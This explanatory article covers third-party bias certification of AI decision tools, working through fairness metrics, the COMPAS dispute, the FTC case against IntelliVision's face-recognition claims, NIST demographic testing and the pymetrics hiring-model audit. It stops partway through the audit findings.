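# Third-party certification of AI products as free of bias

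## What a bias certificate claims and how group disparities are measured

In third-party certification of AI products as free of bias, an outside organisation examines an AI system, or the company that makes it, and states that it meets certain criteria on the treatment of demographic groups. Most of these products make or support decisions about people. Employers use them to screen job applicants, banks to decide on loans, and police forces to match faces against photographs of suspects. Such a system can make more mistakes about one group than about another, or select far fewer people from that group, and a buyer who ignores this risk may end up in court.

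Vendors cite certification results in marketing material, bids for contracts and answers to customers' questionnaires, where they tend to shorten them to "unbiased" or "bias-free". These terms have no settled technical meaning. Statisticians and lawyers measure group disparities in several ways, and when two groups differ in the quality a system is meant to predict, good results on one measure generally make bad results on another unavoidable.

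### Who tests, and what they get to see

A vendor builds the system and a buyer uses it. An auditor, often a private firm, tests the system or checks someone else's test. A regulator enforces any law that applies. The people the system assesses seldom choose it or see their own scores, though they suffer much of the harm from its errors. The vendor or the buyer usually pays the auditor, and both want a good result.

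When a vendor tests its own product, its staff choose the data, the measure and the results to publish. In a commissioned audit, an outside party does the testing or reviews it, within the scope set by the contract. A certifier decides whether the evidence meets a list of criteria, so the value of a pass depends largely on those criteria. A regulator can inspect a product without being invited, use legal powers to demand records, and seek changes or penalties afterwards.

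Commercial services often combine several of these. The *BABL AI* entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI contains the auditing firm's own description of its work on hiring software. BABL AI presents that work as at once a compliance audit, a certification and a bias audit (a test by an outside party of whether a system treats or affects demographic groups differently). Before the audit starts, the firm asks the client whether it has done enough testing to qualify, and offers guidance if it has not. The auditors then read documents the client uploads, interview staff, watch selected steps of the company's bias testing and inspect samples of its test data and results. All of this evidence concerns the client's own testing. The entry does not list a test by the auditor on new data, although it does not claim to list every procedure. Preparing clients beforehand is sensible,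 but it means that a high pass rate among them would reveal little about hiring software in general.

How much an auditor can find out depends on access:

- With outputs only, an auditor can compare how often the system selects members of each group, or change a name on an application and see whether the score moves.
- Historical records add what happened next, such as who did well in the job or repaid the loan. Without them nobody can calculate error rates.
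- Code and training data let an auditor look for variables that stand in for race or sex, retrain the model, and search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same purpose about as well with smaller group disparities.

A management-system certificate covers an organisation's procedures and does not require testing the product's results for bias. The certificate discussed later in connection with Workday, a personnel-software company, is of this kind.

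Vendors usually tell outsiders less than this. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the websites of 19 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments, including their white papers and webinars, because the models and the data behind them were almost always private. Nine vendors mentioned bias without tying the claim to a specific standard, three referred to adverse impact, three to a numerical rule of thumb from US employment law, and one to compliance. The other three made no claim about bias. Fourteen of the 19 gave no information on whether their assessments predicted job performance. Raghavan and colleagues observed that the existence of formal fairness metrics had ended up "giving undue credence to vague claims" rather than forcing vendors to be precise. The survey dates from April 2019, and vendors may do more in private than they describe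 on their websites.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

That numerical rule comes from US employment law, which distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means explicitly treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by deducting points from every woman's score. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice has unequal effects, which can make it unlawful. A minimum height for a job, for example, applies to everyone but excludes more women than men. Software that never receives an applicant's race may avoid disparate treatment and still produce a disparate impact, because schools, postcodes and work histories can correlate with race.

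Auditors measure unequal effects with two simple quantities:

Selection rate = people selected ÷ people assessed

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regarded an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the statistical finding that an employer selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. The ratio is easy to calculate if the employer knows each applicant's race and sex, but missing demographic data has been a recurring problem under New York City's bias audit law.

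The rule was never a bright line. The Code of Federal Regulations adds that a smaller difference may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and that a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and lacks statistical significance. A common way to check significance is to compare the gap between two selection rates, r₁ and r₂, with the gap that chance alone would tend to produce:

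z = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ √( r × (1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and r is the selection rate for both groups combined. Analysts conventionally call a difference significant when z is above about 2 or below about −2, because a gap that large would occur less than one time in twenty if the underlying rates were equal.

The two tests can give different results. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.6, well under the threshold, but z is only 0.9 and the gap could easily be due to chance. If a large platform selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, z is about 4.5 and chance is a poor explanation, but the impact ratio is 0.98, well above the threshold. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A tool that passes 98% of one group and 96% of another has an impact ratio of 0.98, but it rejects members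 of the second group twice as often.

A low impact ratio does not by itself settle a legal case either. According to Raghavan and colleagues, an employer facing a significant disparity can defend its selection method by showing that it is valid and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can then point to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer could have used at little cost. An audit that reports only an impact ratio therefore covers the first step of the legal argument but not validity or alternatives.

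The official standing of the four-fifths rule changed sharply in 2026. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, was still explaining how to apply the rule to software. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing adverse-impact requirements bear on AI selection tools. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.) A 2025 executive order then led the EEOC and the Justice Department to drop disparate impact from their own enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on selection procedures rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*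 (2026) reported that the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding those guidelines in December. The vote was 2–1 and the rescission included the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

Employers still have a reason to calculate impact ratios, though they have less official guidance on how to interpret them. Disparate-impact liability remains in Title VII, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), advised employers that they can still face such claims because the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law. Before the vote, the National Law Review noted that the EEOC's own summary of the plan left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines.

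### Error rates, predictive value and calibration

An impact ratio takes no account of whether the people selected were any good at the job. To bring that in, an auditor needs an outcome for each person. In hiring this might be "qualified", however the employer defines it. The share of a group that has the outcome is the group's base rate. Most systems produce a score, and the buyer or vendor sets a threshold above which the system recommends, approves or reports a match. Three quantities then describe how well the selections agree with the outcomes:

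False positive rate (FPR) = unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people

False negative rate (FNR) = qualified people rejected ÷ all qualified people

Positive predictive value (PPV) = qualified people selected ÷ all people selected

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the main fairness criteria built from these quantities. Error-rate parity, which Chouldechova calls error rate balance, holds when two groups A and B have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate:

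FPR(A) = FPR(B) and FNR(A) = FNR(B)

Predictive parity holds when a positive prediction is correct equally often in each group:

PPV(A) = PPV(B)

Calibration concerns the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. If S is the score and Y = 1 means that the person has the outcome, a calibrated tool satisfies, for every score s,

P(Y = 1 given S = s, in group A) = P(Y = 1 given S = s, in group B)

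In words, a score of 7 means the same chance of the outcome whichever group the person belongs to.

A calibrated tool can still fail predictive parity. Suppose that everyone above the selection threshold has either a 60% or a 90% chance of being qualified, and that the scores report those chances correctly for both groups. If four-fifths of the people selected from group A are in the 90% band, but only one-fifth of those selected from group B are, then 84% of the selected As turn out to be qualified and 66% of the selected Bs. The rates differ because more of the selected As are in the higher band, even though the scores are accurate for both groups.

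These measures matter to different people. A qualified applicant has most reason to care about the false negative rate, the chance that the tool will wrongly reject them. The employer sees only the people it hires, so it will judge the tool by its predictive value. Which error harms people also depends on the setting. A false negative from a hiring tool denies a qualified applicant a chance at the job, whereas a false positive from a criminal risk tool wrongly marks someone as dangerous.

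### A worked example

For example, a hiring tool might screen two groups of 1,000 applicants each. Group A has 500 qualified people and group B has 300. In both groups the tool selects 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified people | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified people selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified people selected | 100 | 140 |
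| All people selected | 500 | 380 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 63% |

Three auditors could correctly report different findings from the same data. An auditor who compared error rates would find them equal across the two groups. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would divide 38% by 50%, get an impact ratio of 0.76, and report adverse impact against group B. With z at about 5.4, the gap in selection rates is very unlikely to be due to chance. A third auditor, looking at predictive value, would report that 20% of the people selected from group A and 37% of those selected from group B are unqualified.

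The tool is too hard on group B by the impact ratio but too lenient by predictive value, because a larger share of the people it passes from group B are unqualified. A vendor who repairs either failure makes the other worse. The next table shows this by changing only the treatment of group B.

| Change for group B | People selected | Impact ratio | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 380 | 0.76 | 20% | 20% | 63% |
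| Match group A's predictive value | 300 | 0.60 | 9% | 20% | 80% |
| Match group A's selection rate | 500 | 1.00 | 29% or more | 0% or more | 60% or less |

No tool could do better than the figures in the last row. Group B has only 300 qualified people, so even a tool that found all of them would have to add 200 unqualified people to reach 500. Both repairs also hold group B to a different standard from group A, which invites a claim of disparate treatment. Raghavan and colleagues argue more generally that technical methods for removing bias create their own difficulties under anti-discrimination law.

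In this example, greater accuracy does not help a tool meet the four-fifths rule. A tool that selected exactly the qualified people would pick 500 from group A and 300 from group B. It would satisfy error-rate parity and predictive parity, but its impact ratio would be 0.60, worse than that of the flawed tool in the first table.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict comes from arithmetic, and a short derivation is enough to show it. Consider a group of N people with base rate p. The tool selects N × p × (1 − FNR) qualified people and N × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified people. Among the people selected, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, by the definition of predictive value. Setting the two descriptions equal gives

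(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV = ((1 − p) × FPR) ÷ (p × (1 − FNR))

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate. The last two factors are then equal, so the false positive rates must be proportional to p ÷ (1 − p), the odds of being qualified. In the worked example, the odds are 1 in group A and 0.43 in group B. With a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, the false positive rate must be 20% in group A and 8.6% in group B. The two rates can be equal only if the tool makes no false positives at all.

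The conflict grows as the groups' base rates get further apart. With base rates of 50% and 48%, the same calculation gives false positive rates of 20% and 18.5%, a gap that many buyers would accept. Buyers can therefore reasonably ask a vendor for near-parity on several measures when base rates are similar, but the request is futile when they are far apart.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about three conditions for scores, with no threshold involved. The first is calibration within each group, in the strong sense that among people given a score of, say, 0.7, 70% have the outcome. The second is that people who lack the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who have it. The second and third are versions of error-rate parity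 for scores. All three conditions can hold together only if the tool predicts every person's outcome with certainty or the two groups have equal base rates.

Neither exception helps a vendor much. Nobody predicts job performance or crime perfectly. Where base rates are equal, the simplest way to meet all three conditions is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for telling people apart, although more informative scores may exist in some cases. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only in a situation close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of human judges assigning probabilities would face the same limits. It does not establish which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues said they did not intend to recommend one.

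All of this assumes that the recorded base rate is accurate, which is questionable because an auditor does not observe who is qualified. The auditor sees only a record, such as a supervisor's rating, which may contain the bias that the audit is meant to find. Suppose that group B in the worked example really had 500 qualified people, as group A did, but that supervisors had wrongly marked 200 of them as unqualified. The tool, having learned from the same ratings, selects 20% of those 200, as it does for everyone else marked unqualified. In total, it selects 240 + 40 = 280 of the 500 qualified people in group B. The true false negative rate is therefore 44%, against 20% in group A, but the auditor still measures 20% for both. Such bias is plausible in hiring, where Raghavan and colleagues cite a growing consensus that employment assessments often disadvantage minority candidates whose performance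 on the job is similar to that of white candidates.

### COMPAS: a tool both biased and unbiased

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a criminal risk tool made by Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software rates their risk of committing another crime on a scale of 1 to 10. Judges and other officials use the scores in decisions such as whether to release someone before trial.

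In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which describes a test it carried out without Northpointe's code. Reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched names and birth dates to court records to see who had been arrested again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor offences. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% were matched wrongly. To compare errors, the reporters used 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up and counted any score of 5 or more, Northpointe's "medium" and "high" categories, as higher risk.

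| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk, while white defendants who were arrested again were far more likely than Black defendants who were to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe replied that the tool was unbiased because a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to prove correct for Black and white defendants. It said the difference in errors naturally results from applying unbiased rules to groups with different distributions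 of scores. ProPublica answered that this was true but incomplete, and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said such a system might be unbiased from the perspective of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's.

Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had its figures badly wrong, but ProPublica measured error-rate parity and Northpointe measured predictive parity. Chouldechova's identity explains why the same tool could fail the first test and roughly pass the second. Because the base rates were 51% and 39%, a tool with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every threshold, including the higher ones that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

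The identity does not settle the argument in Northpointe's favor. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and the identity splits this ratio into three factors that multiply together. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. The tool also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended (72%, against 52% of the white defendants who did), which contributes 1.38. Its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants contributes 0.85, which partly offsets the other two. Different base rates made some gap inevitable if predictive parity was to hold, but they did not by themselves produce a gap this large.

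The harm from the gap depends on how the buyer uses the scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone above the threshold receives the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is then the range of penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a range of twelve months, ProPublica's figures put this difference at about two and a half months. If officials instead used a high score to offer drug treatment, the same gap would mean extra help for Black defendants. The software and its error rates would be identical in both cases, which is a reason to doubt any certificate that covers a product but not how it is used.

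COMPAS also shows that the choice of groups can change the result. Most of the dispute concerned race, and Chouldechova confirmed that the scores were approximately calibrated by race, but they were not calibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, so the rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. An auditor who tested only for race could have certified the scores as calibrated and missed the difference between women and men.

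The results in a bias certificate also depend on the population tested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year data that left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting it lowered the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. This changed the predictive values, which depend on the base rate, but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding held. Likewise, if a buyer uses a tool on applicants with a different base rate from those in the vendor's test, the predictive value in the certificate will no longer hold, even if the error rates do. Pooling results across jobs can also mislead, because the average may hide a disparity in one job. This issue arose with the hiring-test company pymetrics.

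"Free of bias" has no definite meaning until someone names the measure, the groups, the population and, if the tool has one, the threshold. Stated in full, Northpointe's defence would have been that Black and white defendants who were assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and scored 5 or more were arrested again at about the same rate. Others could check that statement, and in substance they did. A judge who read it would also know that it contained nothing about women, other counties, or the defendants the tool had wrongly marked as dangerous.

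## IntelliVision: a face recognition vendor's claim of "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision, a software company in San Jose, California, advertised face recognition with "zero gender or racial bias" without naming a measure, a population or a threshold. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, accused the company of having no evidence for the claim. IntelliVision had sent its software to an independent government laboratory for testing, and the FTC cited the published results against it.

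### What IntelliVision sold and advertised

The company sold to other businesses: equipment manufacturers, large end users, and integrators, which assemble systems from other firms' components. Its parent, Nice North America, built the software into two home products, the 2GIG Edge security system and the Elan Intelligent Touch Panel. Residents register their faces and later scan them to get access.

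According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the bias claims appeared on the company's website from late 2018 to early 2024. The company claimed there that its software could detect faces of all ethnicities "without racial bias", and attributed this to training on "millions of faces from datasets from around the world". In presentations to trade customers, it also claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

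According to the FTC, IntelliVision trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated multiple variants of those same images. Variants may help a model recognize faces from a new angle or in poor light, but they add no new people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that a model can confuse members of a group more often if its training data contain too few of them. Even training on millions of real faces would not have proved the claim of zero bias. Varied training data may help produce similar error rates across groups, but a vendor still has to test whether they did.

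The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory of the US Commerce Department, runs such tests for any developer that submits an algorithm. IntelliVision submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's error rates differed by region of birth and sex, and that it was outside the top 100 algorithms on one of the two main error rates as of 19 December 2023. The complaint gives no error rate for any group, so it doesn't show how large IntelliVision's gaps were. For scale, it refers to NIST's findings about face recognition in general. NIST publishes its results, so a manufacturer considering the software could have looked them up before signing a contract.

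The FTC brought three counts against IntelliVision. The first alleged that the company's accuracy and training claims were false or misleading. The second alleged that its bias claims were false or misleading, or unsubstantiated when the company made them, so the FTC did not have to prove the software was biased. The third concerned a promise that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video. IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

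### How NIST compares groups

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches the threshold, the system reports a match. It can go wrong in two ways:

False match rate (FMR) = pairs of different people reported as a match ÷ all pairs of different people tested

False non-match rate (FNMR) = pairs of photos of one person reported as no match ÷ all such pairs tested

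The false match rate and false non-match rate are the false positive and false negative rates of the previous section, with "same person" as the positive outcome. The ranking in the complaint used the false non-match rate. On a home security panel, a false non-match means the resident has to try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. If the software often confuses members of one group with each other, households from that group get less protection.

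*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) is the main study behind the FTC's general statements. The researchers ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, photos from visa and immigration applications, and photos of travellers at the border. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other sets, the researchers used country of birth as a rough stand-in and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

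Grother and colleagues used one threshold per algorithm for everybody, as most real systems do. Many academic studies instead report false negatives at a fixed false positive rate. Grother and colleagues objected that this effectively resets the threshold to suit the data, which hides differences in false positives.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. They were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and generally lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women's rates were two to five times as high as men's, and the elderly and children had higher rates than middle-aged adults. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the make-up of the training data contributes to these differences. False non-match rates varied much less between groups, usually by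 less than a factor of 3.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* puts the case for the industry. In one example from NIST's data, the false match rate was ten times as high for Black women as for white men, but it was still only 0.1%. This is a fair point about a door lock, which compares a visitor with a handful of residents. It is much weaker when a system searches a large collection of faces, because every stored face is another chance of error. For a search of N faces, NIST's Patrick Grother uses the approximation

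Chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

With 500 stored faces, a false match rate of 0.1% gives a 39% chance that someone who is not in the collection will match somebody who is. A rate of 0.01% gives a 5% chance. Both figures assume that the stored faces belong to the same group as the person searched, and that the software makes 500 separate comparisons, which some algorithms do not. An operator can lower both figures by raising the threshold, but the software will then miss more people who are in the collection. British police forces have had to make this choice.

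### How far the gaps have narrowed

NIST now reports false match rates for 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It compares portraits of people from the same group, with the threshold set to give an overall rate of 3 in 100,000. The best algorithms have become far more accurate since 2019, but large gaps remain in many of them. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June, gives examples from both kinds of test:

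| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two photos, Innovatrics algorithm from 2023 | 1 in 16,000 (Polish men aged 20–35) | 1 in 72 (Nigerian women over 65) | about 220 |
| Searching a collection, one algorithm | 1 in 1,300 (East European men) | 1 in 16 (East Asian women) | about 80 |

Even the false match rate for young Polish men is about twice the overall rate of 3 in 100,000. People of the same age, sex and origin resemble each other more than people paired at random, so a vendor who quotes a rate from random pairs understates the risk of a false match for nearly everyone.

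High overall accuracy does not guarantee small gaps between groups. Grother's example of the most accurate algorithm, which the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020, still has a false match rate of about 1 in 150 in the worst-affected group. This may be partly because of what developers compete on. In 2019, Grother and colleagues wrote that a prime incentive for developers entering NIST's tests was to lower false negatives worldwide, and that NIST planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers to equalise false positives.

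Some developers have done much better. In 2019 the researchers could not detect any difference in false positives for a few search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. In Grother's 2026 chart of searches, which covers eight groups, the two algorithms with the most even results have a false positive rate of about 1 in 200 for the worst-affected group. That is much lower than 1 in 16, but still roughly eight to ten times the rate for the least affected group.

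NIST has not settled on a single number to summarise these gaps. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST was looking for one in 2022 and found none of the candidates perfectly suited. The most obvious candidate, a ratio of the groups' error rates, can make a better algorithm look worse. Suppose one algorithm has false match rates of 1 in a million for group A and 1 in 100,000 for group B, while another has 1 in 1,000 for both. The second has a perfect ratio of 1, but the first would produce fewer false matches for both groups. NIST's current table lists several measures and still labels them drafts.

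### What the order requires

The FTC announced on 14 January 2025 that it had finalized its settlement with IntelliVision, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). The commissioners had approved it 5–0. The order forbids the company to misrepresent the software's accuracy or how its performance compares across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It also bars any claim about accuracy or lack of bias unless IntelliVision has, and relies on, "competent and reliable testing" when it makes the claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and each violation can cost up to $51,744, as the FTC noted when it announced the case.

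The official summary, the Federal Register's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), defines such testing by who does it and how. It must draw on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate it objectively, and experts must generally accept the method as accurate and reliable. The company also has to keep a record of each test, including:

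- the dates, results and methods
- the number and source of the images, and of the people in them
- any changes made to the images, for example to simulate other angles or lighting
- demographic and skin-tone information, where the company collected it
- anything that calls the results into question or contradicts them

The last item would make it hard for IntelliVision to run several tests and report only the most favorable one. But the definition doesn't specify a measure of bias or a maximum allowed gap. It also doesn't require an outside tester, so the company's own staff could do the testing if they are qualified and objective. NIST's existing results would not cover everything in the order, because Grother and colleagues did not try to relate errors to skin tone.

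At least one commissioner meant the complaint to leave out a measure of bias. Ferguson (2024) voted for the complaint but wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that it did not fix the meaning of "bias". He wrote that unequal error rates are one possible definition, and that others might consider the developers' intentions or how hard they tried to avoid disparities. He faulted IntelliVision for using the word without defining it. A reasonable customer could take "zero gender or racial bias" to mean equal false positive and false negative rates, and a seller that makes an ambiguous claim must be able to substantiate every reasonable reading of it.

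That rule is demanding because some reasonable readings conflict. Another customer might take "unbiased" to mean predictive parity, where reported matches are correct equally often in every group. A system with equal, non-zero error rates will fail that test if impostors make up a larger share of attempts in one group than in another. The vendor can avoid this conflict by stating which measure it means, and then it needs evidence only for that measure.

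The order binds only IntelliVision, but other vendors are still subject to the general ban on deceptive advertising. On the day of the announcement, the FTC published advice for them in *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (Ensor, 2024), under the heading "Stick to the facts". A vendor that contested an FTC case in court might face an easier standard. *FTC Put to the Test on Inadequate Testing Claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes a case over building insulation in which a federal appeals court rejected the FTC's view of what counts as reliable testing. Gordon, a lawyer in private practice, concluded that courts are often more flexible than the agency.

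### Whether a test could support "zero bias"

No test on a sample of people can establish that a gap is exactly zero. Suppose a laboratory makes a million comparisons in each of two groups, and the false match rate is around NIST's 3 in 100,000. It should expect about 30 false matches per group. If it finds 30 in one and 42 in the other, the second rate is 40% higher, but chance could easily explain the difference (z is about 1.4). Even after 100,000 comparisons with no false matches, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 100,000. Both calculations are optimistic because they treat every comparison as independent, while real tests use the same photographs many times.

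The problem is worst for small groups. NIST's 2026 test of iris recognition included an analysis of 311,452 searches, but NIST published no results for races other than Black and white because the samples were too small. A vendor could pass that test without anyone learning how well its product works on Asian or American Indian people.

Conditions of use are a separate problem, which more data of the same kind will not solve. In the mugshots that Grother and colleagues tested, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates. In the poorer photographs taken at borders, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to image quality, although the time between photographs may also have affected the mugshot result. NIST says bad photography can create such a gap by, for example, underexposing dark skin. The 2019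 study used no internet or surveillance images, and images taken by a panel in a dim hallway are very different from passport photos.

A vendor could instead support a limited claim, for example that on portrait photographs, at a stated threshold, no group's false match rate was more than three times any other's. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's search test, and Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* lists among them "Top Tier in Fairness for False Positive Identification Rate". This claim at least specifies the error and the test, but a buyer cannot tell from a ranking how large the gap between groups is. According to the same article, users can be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations, but a test of an algorithm on NIST's photographs cannot establish that. Grother's slides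 describe the benchmarks as "! Certification", apparently using the programmer's symbol for "not".

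## pymetrics: a hiring tool that passed its audit and later showed adverse impact

Unlike IntelliVision, the hiring-test company pymetrics named the measure behind its fairness claim, saying that its models met the four-fifths rule. In 2020 it paid researchers at Northeastern University to read its source code and check the claim, and they concluded that pymetrics had passed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics had screened, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the jobs that could be assessed.

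Both results can be right. Before an employer used a model, pymetrics tested it on data from people who had already played its games. The auditors checked that testing, while the later team looked at what happened to the people who applied.

### How pymetrics builds a model

An applicant plays 12 or 16 short online games, based on psychological studies, that pymetrics uses to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning ability. Nobody wins or loses the games. The software records how each person plays and turns this into a set of numbers, 64 in the version the Northeastern team examined.

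Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper that the auditors wrote together with pymetrics staff, describe three sets of players behind each model:

- The "in group" consists of the client's own high-performing employees in the role, usually 50 to 100 people.
- The "out group" is a sample of past players from pymetrics' database, which stands in for ordinary applicants.
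- The bias set, usually more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their race and sex, contains equal shares of each group.

The model learns to distinguish the in group from the out group, so a high score means that an applicant plays like the client's best-rated staff. That is not quite the same as predicting how well the applicant would do the job.

If a firm has mostly hired white men, a model trained on its current staff may favour habits of play that are more common among white men. The games do not ask about race, but play differs between groups. In the bias set from one client's model, the auditors compared each feature across pairs of racial groups and found significant differences in 18% or 33% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test.

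The bias set is pymetrics' safeguard against this. Its software tries many combinations of features to find a model that predicts well and has small gaps between groups on the bias set. The final model must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group at two cut-offs, usually the 50th and 70th percentiles, which separate "not recommended", "recommended" and "highly recommended". If no model is both accurate enough and compliant, pymetrics goes back to the client to redefine the role or choose different employees.

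Bommasani and colleagues treated every application that scored below 0.5, the lower cut-off, as rejected. On average, 41.8% of applications fell below it. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at the ones the software had not recommended.

### The terms of the 2020 audit

In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues call their work a cooperative audit, meaning that outsiders did it with inside access. They signed a contract with pymetrics in March 2020 and did the audit that summer.

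pymetrics paid for it through a grant to the university, and the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings, so a bad result could not have cost them their fee. They considered working for free but decided against it. In their view, an expectation of unpaid audits would shut out people without other funding and exploit graduate students. The arrangement removed one conflict of interest but left another, since the company had still chosen its auditors and negotiated the scope with them.

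The contract allowed the team to publish any findings, including unfavorable ones, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. A non-disclosure agreement barred it from publishing source code, data and internal manuals. The public report therefore omits its section on how pymetrics trains a model, although the 2021 paper outlines the process. Wilson, the lead auditor, has posted the contract and budget online in *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement not to take a job with a pymetrics competitor. Few commercial auditors disclose this much about their terms.

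The auditors received eight of the working files in which pymetrics' data scientists build models. One was a blank template, and seven came from completed client jobs. Only one of the seven included the data behind the model, and the auditors spent most of their time on that one. pymetrics picked the files, five of them at random from the previous six months, and hosted the computer the auditors used. The auditors assumed the company was acting in good faith, but they watched a data scientist train, test and release a model to confirm the process matched the files. pymetrics did not know in advance which tests the auditors would run.

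### What the auditors found

The team set out to answer five questions about pymetrics' process.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code calculate the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No, these appear only in the bias set |
| Can a client get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated data? | The auditors tried and failed |
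| Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | The software would allow it, but manual checks make it unlikely |
| Does the preparation of the data undermine the test? | It affects groups differently, but not enough to change the result |

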